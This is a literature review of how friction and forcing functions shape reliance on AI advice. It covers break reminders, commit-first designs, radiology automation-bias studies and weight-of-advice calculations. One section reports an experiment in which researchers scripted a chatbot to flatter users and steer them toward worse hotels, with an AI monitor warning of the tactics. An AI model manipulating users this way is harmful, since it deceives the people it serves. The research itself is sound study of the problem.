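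Students in the goal group still made fewer visits in the two weeks after the reminders stopped, and some said they had picked up the habit of asking themselves why they were there. This seems to conflict with Haliburton and colleagues' finding that the effect ends with the friction. Typing a reason may teach people something that waiting does not, but a group of about 15 students is too small to establish this. Some of them also typed nonsense when the box annoyed them, and users might do the same with any AI tool that requires a written answer.

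Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024), in *Design Frictions on Social Media*, came closest to measuring attention itself. They gave 30 university students a phone with a mock social media app containing 30 posts. Half the students could scroll freely. The others had to choose one of four reactions, such as "Inspiring!", or press "not interested" before the next post appeared. Afterward, in a surprise memory test, the students saw 20 of those posts mixed with ten new ones and had to say which they had seen before.

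The score for this test, called *d′*, compares the share of old posts that a student correctly calls old (*H*) with the share of new posts that she wrongly calls old (*F*). The formula is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Guessing gives a score of zero. The free scrollers averaged 1.20, and those who had to react averaged 2.89. A student who mistook 10% of the new posts for old ones would recognize about 47% of the old posts at the first score and about 95% at the second.

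Having to react also increased the time students spent on each of the 30 posts from about 7 seconds to 17, and the extra time alone might explain the better memory. The design worked as Ruiz and colleagues intended, because they wanted people to notice what they were looking at, but the designers of one sec would not consider the longer time a success. On a real feed, some people would leave, since a third of those who had to react said it put them off continuing.

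### Using AI less and judging it better

Premise 1 holds for scrolling if "improves" means that people who want to use an app less do so while the friction is in place. For AI advice, reducing use is usually the wrong goal. Chen and Gero make this distinction when explaining their choice of chatbot designs. They considered hiding each answer until a long wait was over, an idea they took from an app that grows a virtual tree while its user stays focused. They dropped it because a long lockout seemed out of proportion to a brief exchange and might feel like a punishment. They accept that such a delay may suit an app that people are trying to leave.

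Suppose a loan officer handles 100 applications and asks for the AI's recommendation on 80 of them. The AI is right nine times out of ten, so he sees 72 correct recommendations and 8 wrong ones, and he follows 6 of the wrong ones. His bank could add friction at either of two points:

- **Before he asks.** A pause halves his requests across the board. He now sees 36 correct recommendations and 4 wrong ones, and if he is no better at spotting errors, he follows 3 of the wrong ones.
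- **After he sees the recommendation.** A question about the applicant's file helps him catch more errors. He still makes 80 requests and sees 8 wrong recommendations, but he follows only 3.

Both designs halve the number of wrong recommendations he follows. With the pause, though, he still accepts three-quarters of the wrong recommendations he sees, and he decides 40 more applications without help, 36 of which the AI would have gotten right. Whether that makes his decisions worse depends on how well he does alone.

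The distinction also changes how a designer should regard annoyance. One student in Lyngs and colleagues' study spent less time on Facebook because the reminders annoyed her, which counts toward success in a study of scrolling. But a loan officer who stops opening the AI tool out of annoyance has not become better at judging its advice.

### The habit of consulting AI

Friction before scrolling resembles friction before consulting AI at all. Someone who opens Instagram out of boredom has not yet seen anything to judge, and neither has a student who opens a chatbot as soon as a paragraph becomes difficult. A student who wants to learn to write may want to ask the chatbot less often. Because one sec's users choose which apps it interrupts, she could in principle set it to interrupt a chatbot. Collins and colleagues' second button, which made people look at a language model's answers less often,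 was friction of this kind.

Even here, the findings may not fully carry over. The most effective part of one sec was the option to back out, which is easy to take when it means putting the phone away. A student who backs out of a chatbot still has a paragraph to write, so she may press "continue" more often. The longer sessions in the Danish experiment suggest another possibility, which nobody seems to have tested. If each visit to the chatbot requires a wait, she may ask for a whole essay at once instead of help with one sentence, and so come to depend on the AI more even as she visits it less.

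### Break reminders in chatbots

At least one social media design, the break reminder, now appears in chatbots almost unchanged. In August 2025, OpenAI added them to long ChatGPT sessions. The reminders tell users they have been chatting for a while and ask, "is this a good time for a break?" (Kumar, 2025, *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break*). OpenAI later listed them among features it had rolled out to all users, but it does not appear to have published figures on whether people take the breaks. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025), the company measures success by whether people return, not by how long they stay. By that measure, a reminder that shortened sessions without reducing visits would not count against ChatGPT.

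California's SB 243 requires such reminders for some users of companion chatbots, which people use for company and conversation. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours during a continuing interaction that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee lists this requirement as existing law. Operators must also file annual reports starting July 1, 2027, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. These reports concern suicide prevention, including how often a chatbot referred users to crisis services, so they are unlikely to show whether the break reminders work.

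Social media evidence on this type of reminder is mixed. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, Mertens and colleagues tested full-screen reminders that appeared when a session passed a limit the user had set. In a three-week trial with 70 iPhone users, the reminders reduced time on the apps that participants found most problematic, but did not significantly improve their confidence in their ability to control their use. TikTok's daily time-limit reminders for teenagers seem to have had minimal effect, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority. ChatGPT's reminder differs from those in the trial because OpenAI, rather than the user, decides when it appears.

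Elapsed time is also a crude sign that someone ought to stop. *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026) interrupted people during phone sessions to ask whether they intended to stop. The longer a session had already lasted, the longer it tended to continue. Some participants saw no need to stop, including one taking a break from work and another deliberately relaxing. A three-hour threshold also misses most use. The Danish teenagers spent 3 hours and 19 minutes a day on social media, but they spread it over dozens of sessions averaging less than four minutes. If teenagers use companion chatbots similarly, few will see the reminder that California requires.

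OpenAI could measure the effect of its reminders by withholding them from a random group of adults and comparing how long people chat and how soon they come back. California law requires companies to show reminders to minors but sets only a maximum interval, so a company could show some minors a reminder every hour and others every three hours, and compare the results.

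## Cognitive forcing functions and how they were tested

A chatbot's break reminder interrupts people on a schedule, whatever they are doing. Researchers who want to reduce overreliance have mostly tried adding a step before a particular decision instead. Buçinca and colleagues borrowed these steps, called cognitive forcing functions, from medicine, and later tests have built on their 2021 experiment.

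### What counts as a forcing function

Here, a cognitive forcing function means a step at the moment of decision that the person cannot skip and that is meant to make them reason about that decision. Buçinca and colleagues describe forcing functions as steps that disrupt shortcut thinking and so cause analytical thinking. Taken literally, their description excludes any step that doesn't cause analytical thinking, so no experiment could show a forcing function failing. Defining the step by its purpose lets experiments test whether it works.

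A captcha adds friction, but it is not a cognitive forcing function. Suppose a bank's software makes a loan officer pick out pictures of traffic lights before it displays the AI's recommendation. The puzzle takes effort and comes at the right moment, but the officer spends that effort identifying traffic lights instead of assessing the applicant. The officer may happen to think about the application while the pictures load, but the puzzle doesn't require it.

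Suppose the software asks the officer to confirm that he has checked the applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and he ticks all three boxes without reading them. The checklist has failed, but it is still a forcing function because every item concerns the decision. A trial in which officers did this would be evidence against forcing functions, whereas a failed trial of the captcha would not.

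A plain wait is harder to classify because users don't have to answer any question about the applicant. Buçinca and colleagues include it because they expect people to form their own answer while they wait and then check the AI's explanation against it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who tested forcing questions about AI-written plans, use a stricter definition. They require the user to engage in "specific reasoning or verification processes" before going on, which would exclude a plain wait because users can spend it thinking about something else. Results for "cognitive forcing functions" therefore come from designs that require very different amounts of thought.

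An experiment's instructions can also work as a forcing function. Researchers sometimes test explanations by asking participants to predict what the AI will recommend. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this task makes people study the explanations more closely than they would when trying to make the right decision, so the explanations look more helpful than they are in ordinary use.

### The meal experiment

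Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analyzed answers from 199 of them. Most of the people they excluded had repeatedly chosen to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate. Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and the best performer in each of three batches received another $3.

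Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a replacement low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. Both choices came from lists of about ten, so someone guessing would get the first right about 10% of the time and both right about 1%.

The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It identified the main source of carbohydrates on 75% of the questions. On the others, it failed to recognize that ingredient and suggested replacing the next highest source, which contained few carbohydrates. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, along with the estimated carbohydrate savings and flavor similarity of four replacements. A participant could catch a mistake by noticing, for example, that the rice on the plate was missing from the AI's list.

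In one design there was no AI. In two plain explanation designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence as a percentage when it was uncertain. Three forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanations but changed how participants reached them:

- In the commit-first design, participants answered without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers expected people to be curious about why the AI disagreed with them.
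- In the waiting design, a message that the AI was processing the image stayed on the screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- In the on-request design, participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The researchers considered this a light form of forcing and expected people to pay more attention to an explanation they had asked for.

Each participant completed two blocks of 13 questions, with a different, randomly chosen design in each. The first question in each block was practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other 12.

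### What the forcing designs changed

The table combines the two plain explanation designs and the three forcing designs, as Buçinca and colleagues did in their main analysis.

| Result | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
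| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made both choices correctly when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Made both of the AI's choices when it was wrong | – | 30% | 26% |

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, the forcing designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% and raised correct choices from 8% to 27%. The share of participants who chose a different wrong ingredient barely changed, from 27% to 26%. The extra rejections therefore seem to have led mostly to right answers, which suggests that people had looked at the plate again. If the designs had only made people suspicious of the AI, more of them would probably have chosen a different wrong ingredient.

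Even so, people who never saw the AI's suggestion chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions. Participants who saw the wrong suggestions with plain explanations scored 41 percentage points lower, and the forcing designs closed less than half of that gap.

The evidence that forcing reduced overreliance is weaker for the complete decision, which includes both the ingredient to remove and its replacement. Participants made both of the AI's choices 30% of the time with plain explanations and 26% of the time with forcing, a difference that could easily be chance. The main finding therefore depends on the choice of ingredient to remove. When the AI was wrong, participants with forcing made both choices correctly more often, but still only 9% of the time.

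Forcing also did not improve accuracy over all questions. Participants chose the right ingredient 56% of the time with plain explanations and 57% with forcing, which implies that forcing made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted an overall improvement and reported that they did not find one. Both groups would have done better by accepting every AI suggestion.

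The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but the experiment was too small to show that they work equally well. Participants gave 663 answers to wrong suggestions across the five designs with AI, or about three answers from each of 44 people per design, so only a large difference between designs was likely to be significant. In the on-request design, someone who never clicks the button cannot follow a wrong suggestion, so part of its effect could come from people using the AI less rather than judging its suggestions more carefully.

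### Did people dislike the forcing designs?

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Other researchers often repeat this trade-off, but the ratings only partly support it. After each block, participants rated four statements from 1 to 5. The only significant difference was that they found the forcing designs more complex than the plain ones, with averages of 2.95 and 2.64. Their agreement that they would like to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the plain ones, and their trust in the AI's suggestions averaged 3.72 and 3.91.

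Participants found the task about as difficult with the forcing designs (an average rating of 2.84) as with plain explanations (2.86), and harder without AI (3.66). They also preferred the forcing designs to working alone, which had an average preference rating of 3.13. A bank that added a forcing step to its AI tool might therefore annoy its officers less than one that removed the tool.

The evidence for a trade-off is largely correlational. Participants who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, while those who found the task harder tended to be better at finding the right ingredient on those questions. One explanation is that the effort that protected people from errors also made the system less pleasant to use. But participants gave their ratings after the questions, so those who had caught the AI overlooking the rice may have trusted it less as a result.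 That would be sensible, since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time.

### Need for cognition

The ratings fell more clearly among people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait with four questions and divided participants at the median. In the higher-scoring half, the forcing designs significantly lowered both average trust, from 3.89 to 3.56, and preference, from 3.75 to 3.44. In the lower-scoring half, trust stayed at 3.93 and preference rose slightly, from 3.73 to 3.86.

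High scorers liked the forcing designs less but seemed to gain more from them. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of high scorers who made both choices correctly from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. The researchers worried that forcing could widen an existing gap, because high scorers already made both choices correctly 44% of the time overall, compared with 23% for low scorers.

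The difference in benefit between high and low scorers is less certain than it looks. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct choices of the ingredient to remove from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. Both gains were significant and nearly the same size. Also, a significant effect in one group but not the other does not establish that the effects differ, especially when each group is only half of a small sample.

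In the meal experiment, people who scored low on need for cognition followed the AI's mistakes less often than high scorers did. With plain explanations, they chose the AI's wrong ingredient 50% of the time, compared with 77% for high scorers, but they chose some other wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16%. By contrast, Shaw and Nave found that people with a lower need for cognition were more likely to defer to AI output without fully evaluating it, according to IE University's *The Student Brain in the Age of Generative AI*. Perhaps many low scorers in the meal experiment were answering too carelessly even to follow the AI.

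Based on their results, Buçinca and colleagues suggest that designers give stricter forcing functions to people with a lower need for cognition, meaning less appetite for effortful thinking, who did not seem to mind them. They also suggest using forcing only for the small fraction of decisions where it is likely to change the outcome, based on the AI's uncertainty and the user's motivation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also identifies need for cognition as a difference between users that matters when tailoring support. A bank would have trouble with the first suggestion because it would have to give its officers a personality test and then assign some of them a more demanding version of the same software.

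### Leaving part of the explanation out

A forcing function can show the AI's suggestion immediately and withhold part of the explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) showed people a suggested solution with no explanation, a full one or a partial one. The partial explanation was meant to make people engage with it by working out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts.

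Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more, this time from explanations in general. Since the full explanation required less work from the reader, these results are some evidence against the idea that making people do more of the thinking protects them better.

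They also seem to conflict with the meal experiment, in which most people followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient even when given full explanations. The results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. If an explanation spells out a path through a network, people can add up the lengths of the links. In the meal experiment, the explanations gave carbohydrate and flavor figures that participants could not verify, and the useful clue was an ingredient missing from a list. This account fits five earlier experiments with 731 people, cited in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone.

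### Questions about an AI's plan

The 2021 designs required people only to answer, wait or click. None asked them to criticize the AI's suggestion, though Ghosh and colleagues describe the experiment as having required users to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. Their own experiment comes closer to testing pointed questions.

They recruited 214 people online to review AI output for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, the AI produced a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which also affected the draft. One included a wrong step, another left out a necessary step, and the third added irrelevant ones. Participants rated how ready the output was, went through one of four designs, rated it again and wrote feedback for the AI:

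- One group chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in including it, either from a list or in their own words.
- Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both questions.
- The control group clicked a button marked "Proceed".

The researchers counted accepting output with a planted error as overreliance. The group asked about assumptions did this least often and the group asked the what-if question did it most often, and only the difference between these two groups was significant. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but no forcing design reduced it significantly compared with the "Proceed" button.

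The paper's results on accuracy, meaning whether people's feedback correctly identified an error or the absence of one, contradict each other. In the raw figures, the assumptions group was the most accurate, followed by the group that answered both questions, the control group and the what-if group. A statistical model that adjusted for tasks and individual differences reversed this order. It also reversed the results for the tasks, with people apparently more accurate on flawed plans than on sound ones. Someone probably coded right and wrong answers backwards in the model. If so, the assumptions question may have improved accuracy compared with the "Proceed" button, but the paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether that difference was significant.

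The researchers separately interviewed 12 people as they tried the assumptions question, the what-if question and the control design. Five had begun with the draft and paid less attention to the plan. To answer the forcing questions, participants had to look at steps they had skipped, and many also went back to the source documents. Six liked the assumptions question best, four preferred the what-if question and one preferred neither. In the main experiment, mental workload over the whole task did not differ significantly between the groups. Asking people about an AI's plan may therefore get them to read it without much extra mental effort, even if reading it does not always help them find the error.

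### Warnings during a conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues separated the effect of interrupting people from the effect of making them respond. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris with a chatbot and then researched a work presentation. At ten set points in 28 exchanges, the researchers had the chatbot try to manipulate the participant. For example, it might flatter them, or describe one hotel warmly and a better-rated, cheaper one in a single flat sentence.

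In two of the groups, a separate AI system monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and the participant saw a message with the name of the suspected tactic and a prompt to reflect. One group could dismiss the message, while the other had to type a reply before continuing. Two more groups learned about the tactics before the conversation began, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. A control group received no help.

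| Group | Followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced how often people chose the worse hotel, from half of the control group, which had no help, to 13% of those who received the warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the warning with a required reply would work best. With only 30 people in each group, the difference between the two warnings could be due to chance, so the results do not establish that the required reply did harm, but they also give designers no reason to add one.

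The number of interruptions may explain why the reply did not help. The monitoring system caught most of the planned manipulation but also raised about four other alerts per person. Participants in the two warning groups therefore received about 13 warnings in 28 exchanges. The required reply had no minimum length and did not have to make sense, so people could treat it as the loan officer treated his checklist. Some of the Oxford students who had to type a reason for opening Facebook similarly entered nonsense.

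Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, by contrast, found that writing a reason improved the mix of claims that people chose to share. Their participants had to explain whether a particular claim was accurate, whereas the dog's questions varied with the conversation and interrupted people planning a trip. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also measured success differently, counting only how often people followed manipulative recommendations. A warning that made participants reject everything the chatbot suggested would therefore have scored well.

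The dismissible warning also worked without making people noticeably better at recognizing manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Neither flagging nor awareness after the tasks differed significantly between the groups. People may have become more cautious without working out what was wrong, which is not quite the analytical thinking that forcing functions are supposed to produce.

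### Errors that a second look cannot reveal

Cognitive forcing failed more plainly in an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, as summarized by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. The 373 participants received biased AI recommendations while making decisions about the risk of violence in mental health emergencies. None of three forcing interventions reduced the bias that the recommendations introduced into people's decisions. The failure was most pronounced among people with a low need for cognition, which fits the pattern in the meal experiment.

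One possible reason is that the AI's mistakes were harder to detect. In the meal experiment, the answer was in the photograph, so anyone who looked again had a fair chance of seeing the AI's mistake. A description of a patient doesn't show whether that person will become violent. Accuracy prompts have a similar limitation, since they reduced sharing most for headlines that already seemed implausible.

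The loan officer will encounter both kinds of error. If the AI has misread an applicant's income, a question about the file could lead him to the right figure. If it is biased against applicants from one neighborhood, each refusal may look reasonable on its own, and he could answer the question carefully every time without discovering the bias. To find it, the bank would have to compare decisions across many applicants.

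## Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer

The commit-first design is older than Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment. Researchers had already asked people to make a prediction before seeing an algorithm's, and psychologists had long studied how people respond to advice after forming an opinion. Their results give reasons to expect both benefits and harm from making a loan officer answer first.

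### What the first answer could change

Answering first could affect the officer's decision at several points:

1. He reads the file without knowing what the AI recommends. This protects him from anchoring, the pull that an answer seen early exerts on a person's own judgment. An officer who has already seen "refuse" may read the file looking for reasons to refuse.
2. The recommendation then appears. If it differs from his answer, he knows that this application needs another look.
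3. His first answer stays on record. He cannot persuade himself that he agreed with the AI all along, and the bank can count how often he changed his mind and how often he was right to.

Comparing answers won't help him catch a mistake that he and the AI both make. If both overlook the same unpaid debt, the AI's matching recommendation will only make him more confident.

Even if the officer notices that the AI disagrees with him, he may not handle the disagreement well. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) draws on a 2015 model of reasoning by Pennycook and colleagues, in which people who notice a conflict between two answers think harder, but some of them use the effort to justify their first answer instead of considering the alternative. An officer who has typed "grant" may search the file for evidence that the AI is wrong. He may also find it unpleasant to change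 his mind. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterward, even though reversing had improved the outcome.

Someone who commits to a judgment first could still defer to the AI after seeing its answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms alone and then reassessed them with an AI system. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had flagged something they had missed, and about as often said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

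### Anchoring on AI advice

Even specialists can follow an AI's answer when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

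| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Dratsch and colleagues compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones, but did not test whether it matters if a suggestion comes early or late. Their results establish that there is a serious problem, but not that a commit-first design would solve it.

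AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another experiment, in which the share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which may help explain the errors. If anchoring works by cutting the search short, making people search before they see the AI's answer is a sensible remedy.

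Expertise offers some protection, though the amount varies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. But the study had only three readers at each level of experience, and the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still got more than half of the wrongly labeled images wrong, so this result is a weak basis for exempting senior staff from a safeguard.

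Timing also matters outside medicine. *First Impressions* (2026) tested whether the order in which people read an AI summary and user reviews affected their attitudes and intentions to buy. The AI summary swayed people more if they read it first, but the reviews had the same influence in either position.

### The weight of advice

Psychologists usually study advice with a procedure called the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which applies it to advice from several AI systems, divides it into three stages: a person makes a judgment, receives advice and makes a final judgment. When the judgments are numbers, researchers can calculate how far the advice moved the person:

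weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the officer values a house at $100,000, then sees the AI's estimate of $160,000 and settles on $120,000. He has moved $20,000 of the $60,000 gap between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 20/60, or one third. A weight of 0 means he ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means he adopted its figure.

The calculation is impossible without his first estimate. If he had seen the AI's 160 at the start and also answered 160, nobody could tell whether he had copied it or would have reached it alone. For participants who had not made a first prediction, Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, substituted the average prediction of people who never saw the algorithm's. That average can estimate what a group would have predicted, but not what one particular person would have.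 The formula is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero.

In these experiments people tend to stay too close to their first estimate. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting, and *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding in research on advice. Averaging one's own estimate with the adviser's is usually more accurate. More advice doesn't correct the problem. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) cite earlier work in which people gave others' opinions roughly the same total weight whether they received two, four or eight.

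The right weight for the AI's answer depends on whether the AI or the officer is more accurate. As *Context of advice* explains, an adviser at least as good as the person deserves at least equal weight. If the errors of the officer and the AI are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the AI is *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²), where *s* is the typical size of the officer's errors and *a* the typical size of the AI's. That weight is one half if they are equally accurate and four fifths if the officer's errors are typically twice as large. The one third he gave the AI is too low in both cases.

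That is true on average over many houses, but not for every house. If this house is worth 150, moving from 100 to 120 cut his error from 50 to 30, and he should have moved further. If it is worth 95, the same move raised his error from 5 to 25. A low weight of advice can therefore be underreliance in one case and a defense against overreliance in another, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

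One explanation for egocentric discounting is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but few of the adviser's. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, also found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that advice lost weight the further it was from the person's own opinion. This is a problem for a commit-first design, because an officer whose figure is badly wrong will be far from the correct advice and may discount it when he needs it most. *Context of advice* reports that people combine estimates well when their own is not among them, which suggests that holding an opinion contributes to the discounting. But an officer will often form an opinion whether or not the software asks him to record it.

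People may discount advice from AI less than advice from other people. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave an AI system's advice an average weight of 0.51, about the same as their own judgment. In a statistical model of their final answers, their own assessments had slightly more weight (0.57) than the AI's (0.41). Under time pressure, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. A busy officer who answers first may therefore still move toward the AI's answer.

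### Comparing the two orders

The weight of advice requires a first answer, so it is poorly suited to studying what happens when people don't give one. Researchers have to compare final decisions between groups instead. Green and Chen did this with online participants who estimated risks, and Fogliato and colleagues did it with veterinary radiologists. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested physicians who used a language model, and Hussein Keke and colleagues gave puzzles to 130 people online.

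| Test and measure of accuracy | Person alone | AI shown at the start | Person answers first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen, loan defaults (score from 0 to 1) | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.823 |
| Green and Chen, defendants awaiting trial (score from 0 to 1) | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.782 | 0.803 |
| Hussein Keke and colleagues, puzzles solved | 33% | 49% | 67% | 100% |
| Fogliato and colleagues, correct findings on X-rays | – | 91% | 90% | 94% |
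| Everett and colleagues, points on diagnostic cases | 75% | 85% | 82% | 87% |

In the experiments, laypeople did better when they answered before seeing the AI's answer, while clinicians did slightly worse, though the overall differences among clinicians could be due to chance. The pattern still fits Yaniv's finding that knowledgeable people discount advice more. Most of these AI systems were more accurate than the people they advised, so discounting their advice would tend to hurt performance.

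### Risk scores and puzzles

Green and Chen's task is the closest to the loan officer's. In their loan test, 732 participants each read 40 profiles of real borrowers and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each borrower had defaulted. Some saw an algorithm's risk score with the profile, and others predicted both before and after seeing the score. For each prediction, participants earned 1 − (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the predicted chance of default and *o* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not.

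Answering first significantly improved judgments about both loans and defendants in statistical tests, but the improvement does not seem to come from spotting the algorithm's errors. Participants who answered first gave a risk score no more weight when it was accurate than when it was misleading. Across the designs, accuracy was higher where people matched the algorithm more often, which would be surprising if answering first worked by making people more independent of it.

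Practice seems to have helped. People who answered first averaged 0.799 on loans before they saw the score for the case at hand, well above the 0.757 of people who never saw any scores. Green and Chen conclude that seeing the algorithm's predictions on earlier cases had trained them. But these participants may have learned little more than how common defaults were. About 26% of the borrowers had defaulted, so someone who answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.806, better than people who saw the algorithm's score from the start. An experienced loan officer already knows roughly how many borrowers default and might gain nothing from this kind of training.

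Answering first did reduce one kind of unequal treatment. In the test about defendants, participants who saw the score at the start tended to predict more risk than the algorithm for Black defendants and less for white defendants. The gap between the two deviations was 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 among those who answered first. This measures bias only relative to the algorithm, so if the algorithm's own scores were unfair, people who stayed closer to them would reproduce the unfairness.

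Fogliato and different colleagues had earlier run a similar experiment, asking online participants to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. They concluded that predicting before seeing the AI's recommendation made no difference. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyzed the results by comparing them with what a fully rational person could have achieved with the same information, and found that people who answered first relied on the AI more appropriately. Whether answering first helps can therefore depend on how the same data are evaluated.

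The large gain in Hussein Keke and colleagues' experiment came instead from greater use of ChatGPT. Participants solved two well-known brain teasers, including one about the price of a bat and a ball that leads most people to a quick wrong answer. They could click on prepared questions to ChatGPT, whose replies were always correct. People who had the chance to try the puzzle first clicked on 1.33 questions on average, compared with 0.63 among those who could ask ChatGPT from the start. Their own first attempts were correct 38% of the time, hardly better than the 33% in the group without ChatGPT.

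Trying and struggling apparently made people more willing to ask for help. This is the opposite of clinging to their first answer, as some worry people will do, at least when that answer is optional, as it was here, and the puzzle makes them doubt it. ChatGPT was never wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether they would also have been better at rejecting bad advice.

### Radiologists and physicians

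Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet health care company, to check 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings each. Eleven of them saw the AI's assessments from the start. The other eight saw them only after completing their own assessment of each image.

The software put a red triangle beside every finding that the AI rated at least 60% likely. This allows a test of anchoring, because findings rated just above and just below 60% should look similar to a radiologist. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessments from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%. Answering first reduced the gap from 28 percentage points to 15.

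These radiologists avoided some of the anchoring, but they then made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. They said the AI was useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, although that difference could be due to chance. Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image, so the second step added little time, perhaps because the radiologists rushed through it.

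Answering first also did not seem to make radiologists take disagreement with the AI more seriously. When they reported something the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's view from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had answered first. These figures are rough because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort. Radiologists who answered first had to judge all 33 findings before any feedback, so a loan officer who sees a recommendation after a single decision might be more willing to reconsider.

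Doctors in a study by Everett and colleagues did reconsider their first answers after seeing the AI's. The 70 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. One group consulted it from the start. The other first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed, then gave the model the case and their answers. After seeing its response, the second group improved their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%. Doctors who had the AI from the start still scored 8.9% higher on these decisions, a significant difference.

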